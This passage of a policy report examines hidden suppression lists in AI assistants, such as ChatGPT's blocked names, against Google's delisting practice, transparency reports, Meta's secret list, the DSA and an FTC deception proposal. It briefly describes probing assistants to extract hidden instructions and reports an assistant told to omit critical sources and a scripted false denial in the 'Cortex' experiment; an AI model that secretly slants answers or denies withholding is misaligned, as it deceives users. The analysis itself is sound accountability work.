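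The method needs a developer interface that lets outsiders write the start of a reply. At the time of the study, Anthropic's interface allowed this, but the interfaces for OpenAI's models, Gemini and Grok did not. The method is also a poor way to find names in an output filter, because the model may contain no information about the filter.

### Why a refusal pattern doesn't prove a list

A model's refusals can be consistent and politically convenient even when no suppression list causes them, as with Perplexity's compressed model. The Oversight Board couldn't determine the cause of its results, and Rager and colleagues say their program can't distinguish intentional refusals from accidental ones without access to the training data.

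*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* describes an attempt to distinguish political censorship from safety refusals. The researchers replaced each sensitive request with a bland question asking whether the model could answer questions on that topic. They counted a refusal of the bland question as censorship, because answering it would not be harmful. This is a good test of whether a model refuses too much, but it can't show whether the model was deliberately censored or accidentally learned to avoid the whole topic.

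Sharp boundaries are better evidence of a list, because a refusal the model learned in training would usually be less precise, affecting related questions and varying with the wording. ChatGPT's name filter, for example, seems to have matched exact spellings. But sharp boundaries can show only that somebody probably built a filter, not who asked for an entry or whether a written policy supported it.

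The absence of refusals also proves little. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* warns that a model can answer every question and still slant its answers heavily. The same model may also behave differently in another language or through another service, so a clean result applies only to the model, language and service the auditor tested.

### Finding six names in a million

Short lists are very hard to find by random testing. Suppose a company blocks six names out of a million, and a tester picks names at random. Each attempt has a 0.0006% chance of hitting a blocked name, so after 10,000 attempts the tester has only about a 6% chance of finding even one.

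| Random attempts | Chance of finding at least one of the six |
|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 6% |
| 100,000 | 45% |
| 500,000 | 95% |

These figures are for a tester who might try the same name twice. A tester who never repeats a name needs about 393,000 attempts for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and about 991,000, nearly every name, for the same chance of finding all six. At ten seconds each, 500,000 attempts in a consumer app would take 58 days without a break, and the company might suspend the account long before then. A developer interface would be faster, but it would not have revealed ChatGPT's filter.

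A failed search is therefore weak evidence against a short list. If 10,000 random attempts find nothing, the tester can be 95% confident only that the company blocks fewer than about 300 of the million names. A list just under that limit would still be about 50 times as long as the one people found in ChatGPT. Long lists are much easier to detect. If a company blocked 10,000 of the million names, 300 random attempts would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

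Testers are more likely to find blocked names if they choose likely candidates. Testing the names of people who had publicly complained about ChatGPT would have turned up Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley and Guido Scorza, but probably not Jonathan Zittrain or David Faber. This method also tends to confirm the tester's theory about who gets blocked, because a tester who tries only complainants will find only blocked complainants.

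In practice, short lists come to light by accident or through a leak. ChatGPT has so many users that someone was bound to type "David Mayer", and once people knew what the error looked like, they could look for other names that triggered it.

A leak can show the list itself, as happened with Copilot's blocked words. The Copilot list, like the Grok system prompt that xAI let users read, gave exact wording that outsiders could not have established as certainly by questioning the assistant. But a company can prevent such leaks by keeping its filter on its own servers instead of shipping it inside the software.

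Instructions that a user coaxes out of a chatbot are weaker evidence, because the model may garble or invent them. They become more credible if several people get the same text in separate conversations. Even an authentic copy shows only what the list contained on one day, and the company may have changed the list by the time anyone publishes the copy.

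## How search engines handle delisting requests

Delisting removes a link from a search engine's results for a person's name but leaves the page online. Europeans have had a right to request it since 2014. Delisting is the closest working model for handling requests to keep someone out of an assistant's answers, because Google has made millions of these decisions under public criteria, and people can appeal when it refuses.

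### The Google Spain judgment

In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two announcements of a property auction to recover Mario Costeja González's social security debts. Twelve years later, both pages still came up in Google searches for his name. He complained to Spain's data protection authority that the matter was long settled and no longer relevant. The authority let the newspaper keep the pages, because the labour ministry had ordered the announcements to attract bidders, but it told Google to remove the links. Google challenged the decision, and the Spanish court referred the legal questions to the EU's highest court.

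In *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held Google responsible for its own use of personal data, separately from the newspaper that had published it. The court reasoned that searching for a person's name gives anyone "a structured overview" of that person's life that would otherwise be very hard to put together. A link in those results can therefore intrude on the person's privacy more than the page it leads to.

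The judgment lets people ask a search engine to remove links from the results of a search for their name if the information is inaccurate, inadequate, irrelevant, out of date or excessive. They don't have to contact the publisher first or prove that the link harmed them, and they can succeed even if the page is true and lawful. As a rule, their rights outweigh both the search engine's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the page by name. The main exception is for people whose role in public life gives the public a stronger claim to the information.

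The right popularly called the "right to be forgotten" is narrower than that name suggests. Google's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs* gives the example of an article about John Smith's trip to Paris. If Smith's request succeeds, the article no longer appears in a search for "john smith" but still appears in a search for "trip to paris". It also stays on the publisher's website, and in other search engines' results unless Smith sends them requests too.

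### From a web form to the High Court

An English businessman whom the courts call NT1 was one of the first people to use the new right. He had received a four-year sentence for conspiracy to account falsely, and his conviction was now "spent", meaning that for most purposes it no longer counted against him in law. In June 2014 he asked Google to remove six links.

A requester fills in a web form that asks for the address of each page, the name people search for, and an explanation of how the page concerns the requester and why Google should delist it, according to Google's *Right to be forgotten overview*. Proof matters most when someone says a page is false, since Google can't question witnesses. Google gives a lot of weight to a court ruling in the requester's favour. But according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2022), the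 requester doesn't need to have won a case against the publisher. Google must delist the page if the requester proves that the information is manifestly inaccurate.

Google first checks that a delisting request is complete, that the requester has a connection to Europe, and that the page contains the requester's name and appears in a search for it. It then weighs the person's privacy against the public interest. Software sorts the requests and can decide straightforward ones. Trained reviewers, some of whom work for outside vendors, handle the rest and can pass difficult cases to senior staff and lawyers. Google's overview page still describes a manual review by professionals, so it is unclear how many decisions involve no human.

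*Five years of the Right to be Forgotten*, a study of Google's own records by Thomas, Bertram and colleagues, found that Google took an average of 85 days to decide a request in 2014 and six days in 2019. NT1 waited about four months. Google agreed to delist one of NT1's six links, then refused to reconsider the other five, even after his solicitors repeated the request (Costello, 2018).

When Google refuses a request, it emails a brief explanation. The requester can then go to court or complain to a data protection authority, which can investigate and order Google to remove the link. NT1, a businessman, sued, and in *NT1 & NT2 v Google LLC* (2018) the High Court of England and Wales ruled on his claim together with that of NT2, another businessman whose request Google had refused.

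NT1 lost his case almost four years after his first request. The Youth Justice Legal Centre's *Anonymity and the right to be forgotten by Google* says he had been fairly well known when he was convicted and was still in business. The judge ordered Google to delist the results about NT2. The European Audiovisual Observatory explains that his offence had not involved dishonesty, that he had pleaded guilty and shown genuine remorse, and that he now worked in a quite different field. The judge awarded him no damages because Google had taken reasonable care.

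### What counts for and against a request

European regulators published 13 criteria for assessing delisting requests six months after the Google Spain ruling, in the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Guidelines on the Implementation of the Court of Justice of the European Union Judgment* (2014). No single criterion is decisive. The table combines the main ones with Google's explanations of how it applies them.

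| Factor | Favours delisting | Favours keeping the link |
|---|---|---|
| Public role | Private individual, especially a child | Politician, senior official, business leader or member of a regulated profession |
| Subject | Health, sexuality, religion or home address | Conduct in a current job or public office |
| Accuracy | Clearly wrong or out of date | True, or plainly someone's opinion |
| Crime | Minor and long ago | Serious and recent |
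| Source | Directory of personal details | News report or government record |
| Risk | Stalking or identity theft | No particular danger |

Suppose a shop assistant paid a fine for stealing a coat when she was 22. Twenty years later, a local news report of the theft is still the first result for her name. She has no public role, the offence was minor, and the report could lose her a job. The only reason to refuse her request is that the report is journalism, and the regulators say this isn't enough by itself. Google should delist the report, though people could still find it by searching for thefts from that shop.

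The local politician's fraud conviction, discussed earlier in relation to assistants, may be as old as the theft, but voters are deciding whether to trust this person with public money. The regulators suggest asking whether the information would help protect the public from improper conduct, and here it clearly would. Google refused a similar request from a Bulgarian politician to delist 11 pages about allegedly illegal professional practice. Some of the pages also mentioned the politician's sexual orientation, which is normally a strong reason to delist, but the politician had already disclosed it in a book.

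Even politicians can get a page delisted when it reveals private details. Thomas and colleagues describe a former politician who asked Google to delist three reports about his departure from politics over a drug scandal. Google agreed because the reports included his home addresses. But a search engine can't delist only part of a page, so this also hid the account of the scandal from people searching for his name. An assistant could instead describe the scandal and leave out the addresses.

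The law has since become more favourable to requesters. Under the older rules, people objecting to a link had to show compelling grounds. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) explains that under the GDPR, requesters only have to point to their particular situation, and the search engine must then show compelling grounds for keeping the link.

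### Millions of links

Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law* counts 1,728,375 requests between May 2014 and 16 February 2025, covering about 6.8 million web addresses. Google had delisted 51.3% of the addresses it had reviewed, or just over three million. That percentage excludes roughly 900,000 addresses still awaiting review or more information.

The overall share of reviewed addresses that Google has delisted grew from 43.4% in February 2018, according to Fortune (2018), to 51.3%. If Google counted addresses the same way throughout, it must have delisted roughly 56% of those it reviewed after February 2018. Annual requests also rose, from about 119,000 in 2019 to 161,000 in 2023 and 177,000 in 2024.

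Requests from Poland have risen much more sharply. Polskie Radio's *Surge in Polish requests to remove search results* (2026) reports, citing Google's figures, that Poles made about 13,800 requests in 2024 and nearly 24,200 in 2025. Google approves about half. Most requests concern false content on sites such as social media, news outlets and business databases.

Since 2016, private individuals have made about 91% of delisting requests, and politicians and government officials just under 2%. Thomas and colleagues found in 2019 that Google delisted 97% of pages with personal information such as addresses and photos, 48% of pages about crime, and only 3% of pages criticising someone's politics. Anyone who suspects Google of quietly helping politicians can at least check that suspicion against the last figure, although it comes from Google and is seven years old.

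Google's *Search removals under European privacy law visible changes* says that Google deleted spam requests from its totals in 2017 and fixed a calculation error in 2019, which removed 65,063 addresses. These corrections are too small to change the overall picture.

### A notice on nearly every name

Google's *How are you implementing the recent Court of Justice of the European…* says that in Europe, a search for most names brings up a notice that results may have been modified, whether or not Google has delisted anything. A notice that appeared only when Google had removed something would reveal who had probably made a request. The regulators objected to such selective notices and recommended a general statement instead.

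The general notice protects requesters but tells users very little. Search Engine Land's *Why Everyone In The EU May Look Like They’ve Made A “Right To Be Forgotten” Request In Google* notes that Google originally aimed to show when it had censored a particular set of results, which the general notice can't do. The notice does at least remind people that the results may be incomplete, which ChatGPT's error message did not.

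### How far a delisting reaches

In 2016 the French data protection authority fined Google €100,000 for delisting links only on its European sites, which left them findable on its other sites. Google challenged the fine, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that EU law requires delisting across the EU but not worldwide (*The operator of a search engine is not required to carry out…*, 2019). The Court noted that many countries don't recognise a right to delisting or would balance privacy and access to information differently. It left national authorities free to order worldwide delisting in individual cases.

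The Court also said that Google must prevent, or at least "seriously discourage", people in the EU from reaching the links through its non-European sites. Google removes a delisted link from all its European sites. On its other sites, including google.com, it hides the link only from users who appear to be in the requester's country. So a user in France could apparently still use google.com to find a link that Google had delisted for someone in Spain. National courts must decide whether this is enough.

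ChatGPT's name blocks were not limited by location. The block on Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, also applied to a reporter for Ars Technica, an American publication. An assistant could limit blocks by the user's location, as Google does with delistings, but the company would first have to decide which country's law justified each block.

### Who should decide first

Critics have long objected that delisting lets a private company decide what the public can find. Google itself has said that "as a private organization, we may not be in a good position to decide". The usual reply is that regulators and courts can overrule Google, as the High Court did for NT2.

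When Google refuses a delisting request, the requester knows and can complain, but when it wrongly grants one, the people who would have wanted the page don't know it is missing. Website owners can ask Google to reconsider, but they may have little reason to do so over one old article. Appeals will therefore correct wrongful refusals far more often than wrongful delistings, which serves requesters much better than the public.

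Critics fear that this encourages Google to approve requests too readily. Google refuses to delist nearly half of the links it reviews and almost all of those about politics, which is somewhat reassuring. But some refusals are for duplicate requests or broken addresses, so Google defends the public interest less often than the overall rate suggests. Google also risks little by refusing in good faith. NT2, for example, won his case but received no damages.

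### Links and sentences

The reasoning in Google Spain applies at least as strongly to an assistant. A search engine gives users a list of links to piece together, whereas an assistant writes the profile for them when asked "Who is Brian Hood?" Under the 2014 guidelines, the ruling can extend to other intermediaries. However, the safeguards that make delisting tolerable depend on features of search that assistants lack.

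Delisting removes a page from the results of searches for a particular person's name. If Hood had persuaded Google to delist an article about the bribery scandal, someone searching for the scandal could still have found it. ChatGPT's filter cut off any answer containing his name, including one about the whistleblowers in the case. Delisting also affects namesakes much less, because removing an article about one John Smith leaves pages about every other John Smith in the results.

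An assistant with web search could copy this by skipping a listed page only when the user asks about that person. But it may have learned the same facts in training, and a conversation has no clear equivalent of a name search. If a user asked about a mayor's scandal and then said, "Tell me more about the mayor," the company would have to decide whether that counts as a name search. Google's FAQ gives Search, Image Search, Video Search and Google News as examples of services that delisting covers, but doesn't mention Gemini, so people can't tell from it whether Gemini will still use an article they have had delisted.

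A delisted page can also still be found. A historian can look in the newspaper's archive, use different search terms or compare Google's results in two countries. A sentence that an assistant leaves out has no URL, and although the fact may still be on the web, nothing in the answer prompts the user to look for it. Because answers vary, its absence from one of them also does little to prove suppression. The omission matters less when the assistant invented the statement, as with the murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, because there was no source to find.

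Europeans can take complaints about assistants to the same authorities that handle complaints about search engines. But the rules for search engines are better developed. Over more than a decade, two sets of guidelines and a series of court rulings have clarified what search engines must do, including what proof they can require and where delisting must apply. noyb's complaints about ChatGPT show how slowly the authorities are resolving the equivalent questions about assistants.

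### What an assistant could copy

| Step in search | Could an assistant use it? |
|---|---|
| The requester gives a page address and a name | With changes: they would give the question they asked and the statement they object to |
| The company checks that the page appears | Yes, but it would have to ask the question many times |
| The company applies public criteria | Yes, and OpenAI's are already similar |
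| The removal affects only searches for the name | Partly, and most easily for web sources |
| The company explains a refusal | Yes |
| A regulator or court can overrule it | Yes in Europe, though guidance is lacking |
| Users see a general notice | Yes |
| The company publishes figures by subject and outcome | Yes |

Most of these steps need no new technology. A general notice beneath answers about named people would be easy to add, and would be more useful than it is in search, because users could then look for the missing information elsewhere. Limiting the removal to the right questions is the hardest step to copy, because the assistant must work out what each user is asking.

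Delisting begins when someone asks for it, so Google has no procedure for telling people about removals they never requested. An AI company that adds names on its own initiative, as OpenAI may have done with Jonathan Zittrain's, would also have to tell those people and give them a way to get off the list.

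## What platform transparency reports show and leave out

Governments and courts also ask search engines and social networks to remove posts and links, and the larger companies publish figures on how they respond. These transparency reports are an obvious model for an AI company that wants to account for its suppression lists. But companies developed them for material that already exists, and an assistant writes each answer only when someone asks for it.

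### Nine links in Australia

Google reports on government removal requests for six months at a time and describes some that may interest the public. The edition online in September 2025 includes this one:

| What a reader might ask | What Google reported |
|---|---|
| Who asked? | Australia's eSafety Commissioner, in three requests |
| On what ground? | The Online Safety Act 2021, for material depicting crime, cruelty and violence |
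| How many items? | Nine web addresses in Google Search |
| What did Google do? | Removed all nine from its results in Australia |

This is far more than anyone knows about most of the names ChatGPT blocked. An Australian who dislikes the decision knows which public body to question and which law to complain about. But Google doesn't give the addresses of the nine pages, so readers can't check whether they fitted the description. One could have been a news report with footage of an attack. The description also leaves out whether the pages' owners heard about the removal.

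Some "government" requests come from private parties. The same edition describes a law firm that sent Google 15 court orders about copyright and asked it to remove 104 web addresses from Search in Australia. Google removed 79 and asked for more information about the rest. It counts such requests because a court issued the order, even if the order was against someone other than Google. *Our Content Removal Transparency Report for January to June 2021* explains that Google reports separately on requests that private people make under privacy or copyright law, including delisting requests.

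Maynard's *Transparency Data* charts Google's figures on government removal requests since 2019, which cover 160 countries, 42 products and 22 stated reasons for removal. One request can name many items, and Google lists six possible outcomes: removed under the law, removed under its own policies, already removed, not found, not enough information, and no action. Maynard's removal rate combines the first three, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that Google agreed to most of what a government wanted.

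One item in a report may represent more than one thing. According to Google's *What is a content removal request?*, one address can relate to hundreds or thousands of adverts. Google counted the adverts it had removed until early 2012, when it changed its method, so comparing figures from before and after the change could be misleading.

The stated reason for a request can also mislead. Google says that governments cite defamation, privacy and even copyright laws to try to remove political speech, so a request that it files under defamation could be about a false accusation or an accurate criticism of a minister. The Daily Star's *Bangladesh made 279 requests for content removal in first half of 2025* (2025) reports that, according to Google's figures, Bangladesh asked the company to remove 1,023 items in six months. The government replied that it hadn't asked for the removal of news or commentary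 unless they involved misinformation or propaganda, and that Google's categories don't include propaganda. Readers can't check the government's account without seeing the items.

### What European law adds

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes some of this reporting compulsory. Three of its articles are especially relevant:

- Article 14 requires companies to explain in their terms what content they restrict and how, including their use of automated tools and human reviewers.
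- Article 15 requires regular reports on orders from authorities, complaints about illegal content and the company's own moderation decisions.
- Article 17 requires a company that hosts users' content to give reasons to a user whose post or account it restricts.

Online platforms must also send those reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. The database has received billions of them. Researchers can use it to compare how platforms enforce their rules and how often they rely on automation. But each platform describes its own decisions, and the database doesn't include the posts, so it is a poor way to check whether a particular decision was right.

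Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) records 36 removal orders from EU authorities in the first half of 2025 for the services it covers, all concerning YouTube. Romania sent 19 of them, and Google took a median of 17 days to act. In the same six months, Google Maps received 930,825 complaints alleging defamation, presumably mostly about reviews of businesses. Google processed about two-thirds of all complaints about Maps with no human involvement. A report limited to government demands would have left out almost all of this activity.

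The report shows no removal orders for Google Search, but it counts only orders that meet the conditions of Article 9 of the DSA. Google puts other demands in its worldwide report. The September 2025 copy of that report included three court orders to remove 115 addresses from Search in France over sports broadcasts. Google warns that the two reports aren't necessarily comparable.

Standard categories can still produce odd results. In its report for 2025, OpenAI counted warnings to users as suspensions of service, so its suspension total includes people who could still use ChatGPT.

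### Answers have no uploader

Lawmakers wrote these duties mainly with users' posts in mind. If Facebook removes a post, it can tell the author, record the post's web address and restore a copy if the author wins an appeal. When ChatGPT cut off an answer about Brian Hood, the deleted text came from OpenAI's own model. Hood had posted nothing, and the user had supplied only a question. Article 17 protects the person whose content a company restricts, and nobody clearly fits that description in this case.

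OpenAI's DSA report for 17 February to 31 December 2024 lists the actions the company could take, such as closing accounts, disabling links to shared conversations and blocking particular search results. It doesn't list stopping an answer at a person's name, although ChatGPT did this for at least six names during that period. OpenAI may well have met its legal duty, because companies have to report their own decisions about information that users provide. But someone who relied on the report would not have known that the name filter existed.

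It is also unclear what an AI company should count. Google Search has a similar problem, since one action may remove a single image or affect a whole website, and Google reports these at different levels. A single name in an output filter might cut off ten answers a year or ten million. A useful report would need to give both the number of entries and the number of answers they changed. Changed answers are easy to count if the filter keeps a log, but nearly impossible to count if the company removed the information during training.

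Article 14 is easier to apply because it concerns rules, which a company can publish without identifying an uploader or counting answers. OpenAI says on its *Transparency & content moderation* page that it uses blocklists, among other tools, to find content that may break the law or its policies, and that it may block certain search results. But the page has little information about what is on the blocklists. OpenAI adds that it "may" give reasons when it takes action over a user's content or activity. This doesn't obviously help someone who asked an innocent question about Hood, since OpenAI had taken no action against them.

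### ChatGPT's designation

The DSA has extra rules for services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT counts as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Its search feature is far above the threshold, with about 185.6 million monthly users in the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

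OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. It must assess and reduce risks to elections, fundamental rights and public security, among other things. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that OpenAI must also undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

It is unclear how far these duties extend beyond web search. ChatGPT can answer without searching, and the Commission calls it a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine compare it with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messages. They argue that ChatGPT's chat function may still be a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If the Commission agrees, the assessment should cover name filters. Otherwise OpenAI might have to assess the risks of making ChatGPT skip a newspaper's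 website but not the risks of blocking every answer that names the newspaper's editor, even though users would see both effects in the same chat window.

Even a broad assessment needn't reveal any entries, because OpenAI could describe the risk of blocking lawful information in general terms. Article 17 applies to companies that host content, so classifying ChatGPT as a search engine probably doesn't oblige OpenAI to tell publishers when it blocks their sites. The risk assessment may help publishers more, because the DSA mentions media pluralism. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI should examine how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility.

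ChatGPT appears to be the only standalone assistant that the Commission has designated. Anthropic calculated that its number of EU users was well below the threshold in the six months to October 2025. An assistant can also come under the extra rules as part of a larger service. The research group AlgorithmWatch is using the DSA's data access provisions to study whether AI Overviews in Google Search harm news sites. Google's 2025 report covers Search but not the separate Gemini app, so a restriction in Search could attract more scrutiny than one in the app.

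### Meta's dangerous people and groups

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has a secret list of people and groups it considers dangerous. Meta bans them and restricts what everyone else may say about them. This list is much better documented than any AI company's. The Intercept reproduced it in the October 2021 article *Revealed*, and it had over 4,000 entries.

The list had three tiers. Users could not praise anyone in the strictest tier, even for something nonviolent. They could praise nonviolent actions by those in the middle tier and freely discuss groups in the lowest. Entries included Islamic State commanders, but also over 200 musical acts, an Iranian tractor company and a 14-year-old Kashmiri child soldier who had died. The rules could produce false matches too. A moderator told The Intercept that sharing a picture of Taika Waititi as Hitler in the comedy *Jojo Rabbit* could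 get a user banned.

Nearly 1,000 entries on Facebook's list cited a US Treasury sanctions list as their source, and some included passport numbers apparently taken directly from it. Facebook had apparently made American foreign policy part of its rules for users everywhere. A report on government demands would not have shown this, because a company can copy a public list without receiving a government request. Just Security's *So What Does Facebook Take Down* argues that Facebook should acknowledge these choices as its own.

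The leak also let outsiders examine the list for bias. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, pointed out that hundreds of mostly white right-wing militias were in the lowest tier, while the strictest rules fell most heavily on Muslim regions and communities. Facebook said it sorted groups by their behaviour and that its strictest tier included over 250 white supremacist groups. Facebook's published rules alone wouldn't have given either side enough information to make its case.

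Facebook justified its secrecy by saying that publication could endanger staff, create legal risks and help banned groups evade the rules. It gave The Intercept no details of any specific threat to staff. Meta later repeated the points about safety and evasion to a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published on openparliament.ca.

The Oversight Board had already asked the company to publish the list, or at least some examples, after a case about a post quoting a Nazi. Facebook declined in February 2021. In March 2024 the Board asked only for the number of entries in each tier and how many Meta had added and removed over the past year. Meta refused, saying in *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* that without the full list the numbers had "the potential to be misinterpreted and would provide data without meaning".

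SMEX, a digital rights group, objected that Meta was using its refusal to publish the list as a reason to withhold the numbers. This criticism is persuasive because it is hard to see how a banned group could use a yearly total to evade the rules, and Meta could have published an explanation alongside the total.

The same advice from the Board shows that counting a list's entries isn't enough to judge its effect. Meta had been treating the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", as praise whenever it referred to someone on the list. The company admitted that this could remove posts that weren't meant to support terrorism. In July 2024 it agreed to remove such posts only if they also showed certain signs of violence or broke another rule. That change could greatly reduce the list's effect on Arabic speakers without removing any entries.

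The list remains secret. In June 2026 Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* still marked the request to publish it "No further action". Meta has published criteria for removing entries. A person or group must no longer be involved in violence or hate, must not be a symbol that others use to promote violence or hate, and must not have any of three US government designations for terrorism or drug trafficking. Any one of those designations is therefore enough to keep a person or group on the list.

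In 2021, the Board also recommended that Meta publish the number and outcomes of government requests to remove posts for breaking Meta's own rules rather than national law. Almost five years later, Meta described that work as "In progress". An AI company that counted only legal orders could leave the same gap in its figures, because a ministry could instead report an answer for breaking the company's policy.

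### What AI companies report

OpenAI publishes figures on government requests for user data, but these don't show how often governments try to change ChatGPT's answers. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page listed 620 "non-content" requests, 146 "content" requests and 28 emergency requests for the first half of the year. The "content" requests are demands for users' data, presumably including what people wrote in their chats, rather than demands to remove content.

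Governments can submit removal requests to OpenAI through an online portal. OpenAI's EU help page directs them to it, and the company tells Brazilian authorities to use the same portal for requests about election content. The public figures on such demands cover only the EU. OpenAI says in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* that it received no orders from member states' authorities that year, either to act against illegal content or to provide information. It also reported none for 2024.

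Those zeros are informative, but they cover only legally binding orders under the DSA. They exclude informal requests from ministries, demands from governments outside Europe and privacy requests from individuals, any of which could lead to an entry on a suppression list.

In June 2026 Google's index of transparency reports included Search, YouTube and Maps but had no separate report for Gemini. Google's worldwide report on government removal requests covers dozens of products, but it is unclear whether Gemini is one of them or how Google would count a demand to change an answer. It is also unclear whether Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI publish figures on demands to change their assistants' output. The lack of a known figure doesn't mean there were no demands. For example, outside monitors revealed Turkey's order against Grok's X account.

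Even complete figures on government demands would leave out websites that a company suppresses after user reports. OpenAI lets people report websites, and its Model Quality team may then apply filters to stop ChatGPT from relying on sources it considers unreliable. These filters could improve many answers, but OpenAI's help page doesn't mention telling a site's owner, offering an appeal or publishing the number of sites affected. If OpenAI filtered out a small newspaper after a report, the editor might notice only that fewer readers were arriving from ChatGPT.

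## Disclosure rules for AI companies

Companies and governments have also written disclosure rules for AI, but none of the main American and European ones would clearly have revealed the names that ChatGPT blocked in 2024. Most concern how a model should behave in general or whether it could help cause a disaster, and neither category covers a filter that stops a response at the name "Jonathan Turley". The closest is a July 2026 proposal by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to treat some undisclosed changes to an assistant's answers as deception.

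### What companies publish by choice

OpenAI's behaviour specification, the Model Spec, has rules on topics and sources. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, quotes its instructions not to respond "with erotica or gore" and to answer factual questions with "evidence-based information from reliable sources". The rule on sources doesn't identify the unreliable ones.

OpenAI's Model Spec would not have revealed the blocked names. The February 2025 version included the heading "No topic is off limits", yet ChatGPT was still cutting off its replies at Ted Rall's name about two months later. OpenAI could reasonably deny any contradiction, because the document covers the model's behaviour and not a separate filter.

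Anthropic calls its specification for Claude a constitution. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. This notice is modest, but much better than the scripted denial in the *Cortex* experiment. However, Claude couldn't give this notice if a filter cut off its answer.

Anthropic also publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025, after the "white genocide" incident. Anyone reading a published prompt could spot an instruction like Grok's earlier one on sources. But readers have to trust that the text is complete and current. Anthropic has not always included its instructions for tools such as web search, which are an obvious place to exclude a source. Publishing ChatGPT's system prompt would probably not have revealed the six names,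 since they were in a filter.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. In the 2024 edition, companies got credit for disclosing which behaviours their models permit, restrict and prohibit. A company could earn that credit with a general policy while keeping a secret list of names, so a good score does not show that a company has no such list.

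### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would apply a much older law, Section 5 of the FTC Act, to these design choices. Section 5 prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions.

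The FTC's argument starts from the claim that AI companies advertise their systems, directly or by implication, as aiming for the best output that technology and resources allow. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) gives two of the FTC's examples: Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC reasons that customers therefore expect truthful answers that serve their own goals. On this reasoning, a company that secretly steers answers toward another goal is selling customers a deliberately worse product.

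Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three kinds of steering that concern the FTC: adjusting factual answers to fit an ideology, building in "equity" goals, and avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users. The third closely resembles a suppression list of topics. Such a list would be open to challenge whatever the company's motive, whether to please a politician or to avoid embarrassment.

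The FTC makes several exceptions. Ordinary mistakes caused by the limits of the technology don't count as deception, although a company could still deceive people about how often they happen. The FTC also doesn't object to measures against cyberattacks, or to blocking content that the First Amendment clearly doesn't protect.

The theory has some force when applied to the blocked names. People who asked ChatGPT about Turley wanted to know who he was, and OpenAI had an undisclosed reason for not telling them. The exception for unprotected speech could cover a defamatory story about him but not his true biography. However, the FTC would also have to show that the block misled people about something important to them. The error message made it obvious that they weren't getting an answer, and few people would choose a different assistant because of six names. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal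 Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, urges particular caution about presuming that steering matters to consumers when it affects only some answers on contested topics.

Grok's instruction on sources fits a deception claim much better. Grok's answers looked normal, but leaving out articles critical of Musk could change their substance, which is hard to reconcile with selling a "truth-seeking" assistant. The false reply in *Cortex* would also be a good target for the FTC if a company used it in a real product, and the agency could call it misleading without a theory about ideology.

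### What would count as disclosure

A company could avoid liability by telling users about the steering. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* quotes the FTC's example, a clear and conspicuous statement that the system's outputs "prioritize certain objectives over what users request and otherwise expect". A line in the terms of service would not be enough, nor would a single notice that later appears only in the fine print. The further a restriction departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be.

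Companies have little other guidance. In *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), for example, Arnold & Porter asks whether a company could simply state that its outputs comply with anti-discrimination law. It is also unclear how often a company would have to repeat a disclosure, or what a business that builds on another company's model would have to tell its own customers.

A general warning about a suppression list might be enough to satisfy the FTC. OpenAI could have put "ChatGPT may withhold information about some people" beside ChatGPT's answers without identifying anyone. Users would then have had a better idea of why an answer stopped. But Turley would still have had to discover the block himself, and nobody outside OpenAI could have judged whether it was justified.

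The standard could also undervalue detailed disclosure. xAI let users read the exact line about Musk and Trump, which was far more informative than a general warning would have been. But most people never read a system prompt, so the FTC probably wouldn't consider that disclosure prominent enough. To inform both ordinary users and researchers, a company would need a short notice in the product and a more detailed record elsewhere.

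### The attack on Colorado's law

The FTC also wants to use its theory against state laws that could lead companies to change their AI models' answers. In announcing the proposal, the FTC said Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act appears to "coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models" (FTC, 2026). In December 2025, President Trump had ordered the FTC to address such laws.

Colorado's original act aimed to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI sued over it in April 2026, the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and a federal court temporarily barred the state from enforcing it. Legislators replaced it in May with a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. PPC Land reports that the new law gives people disclosure rights over automated decisions and lets the state attorney general seek up to $20,000 per violation.

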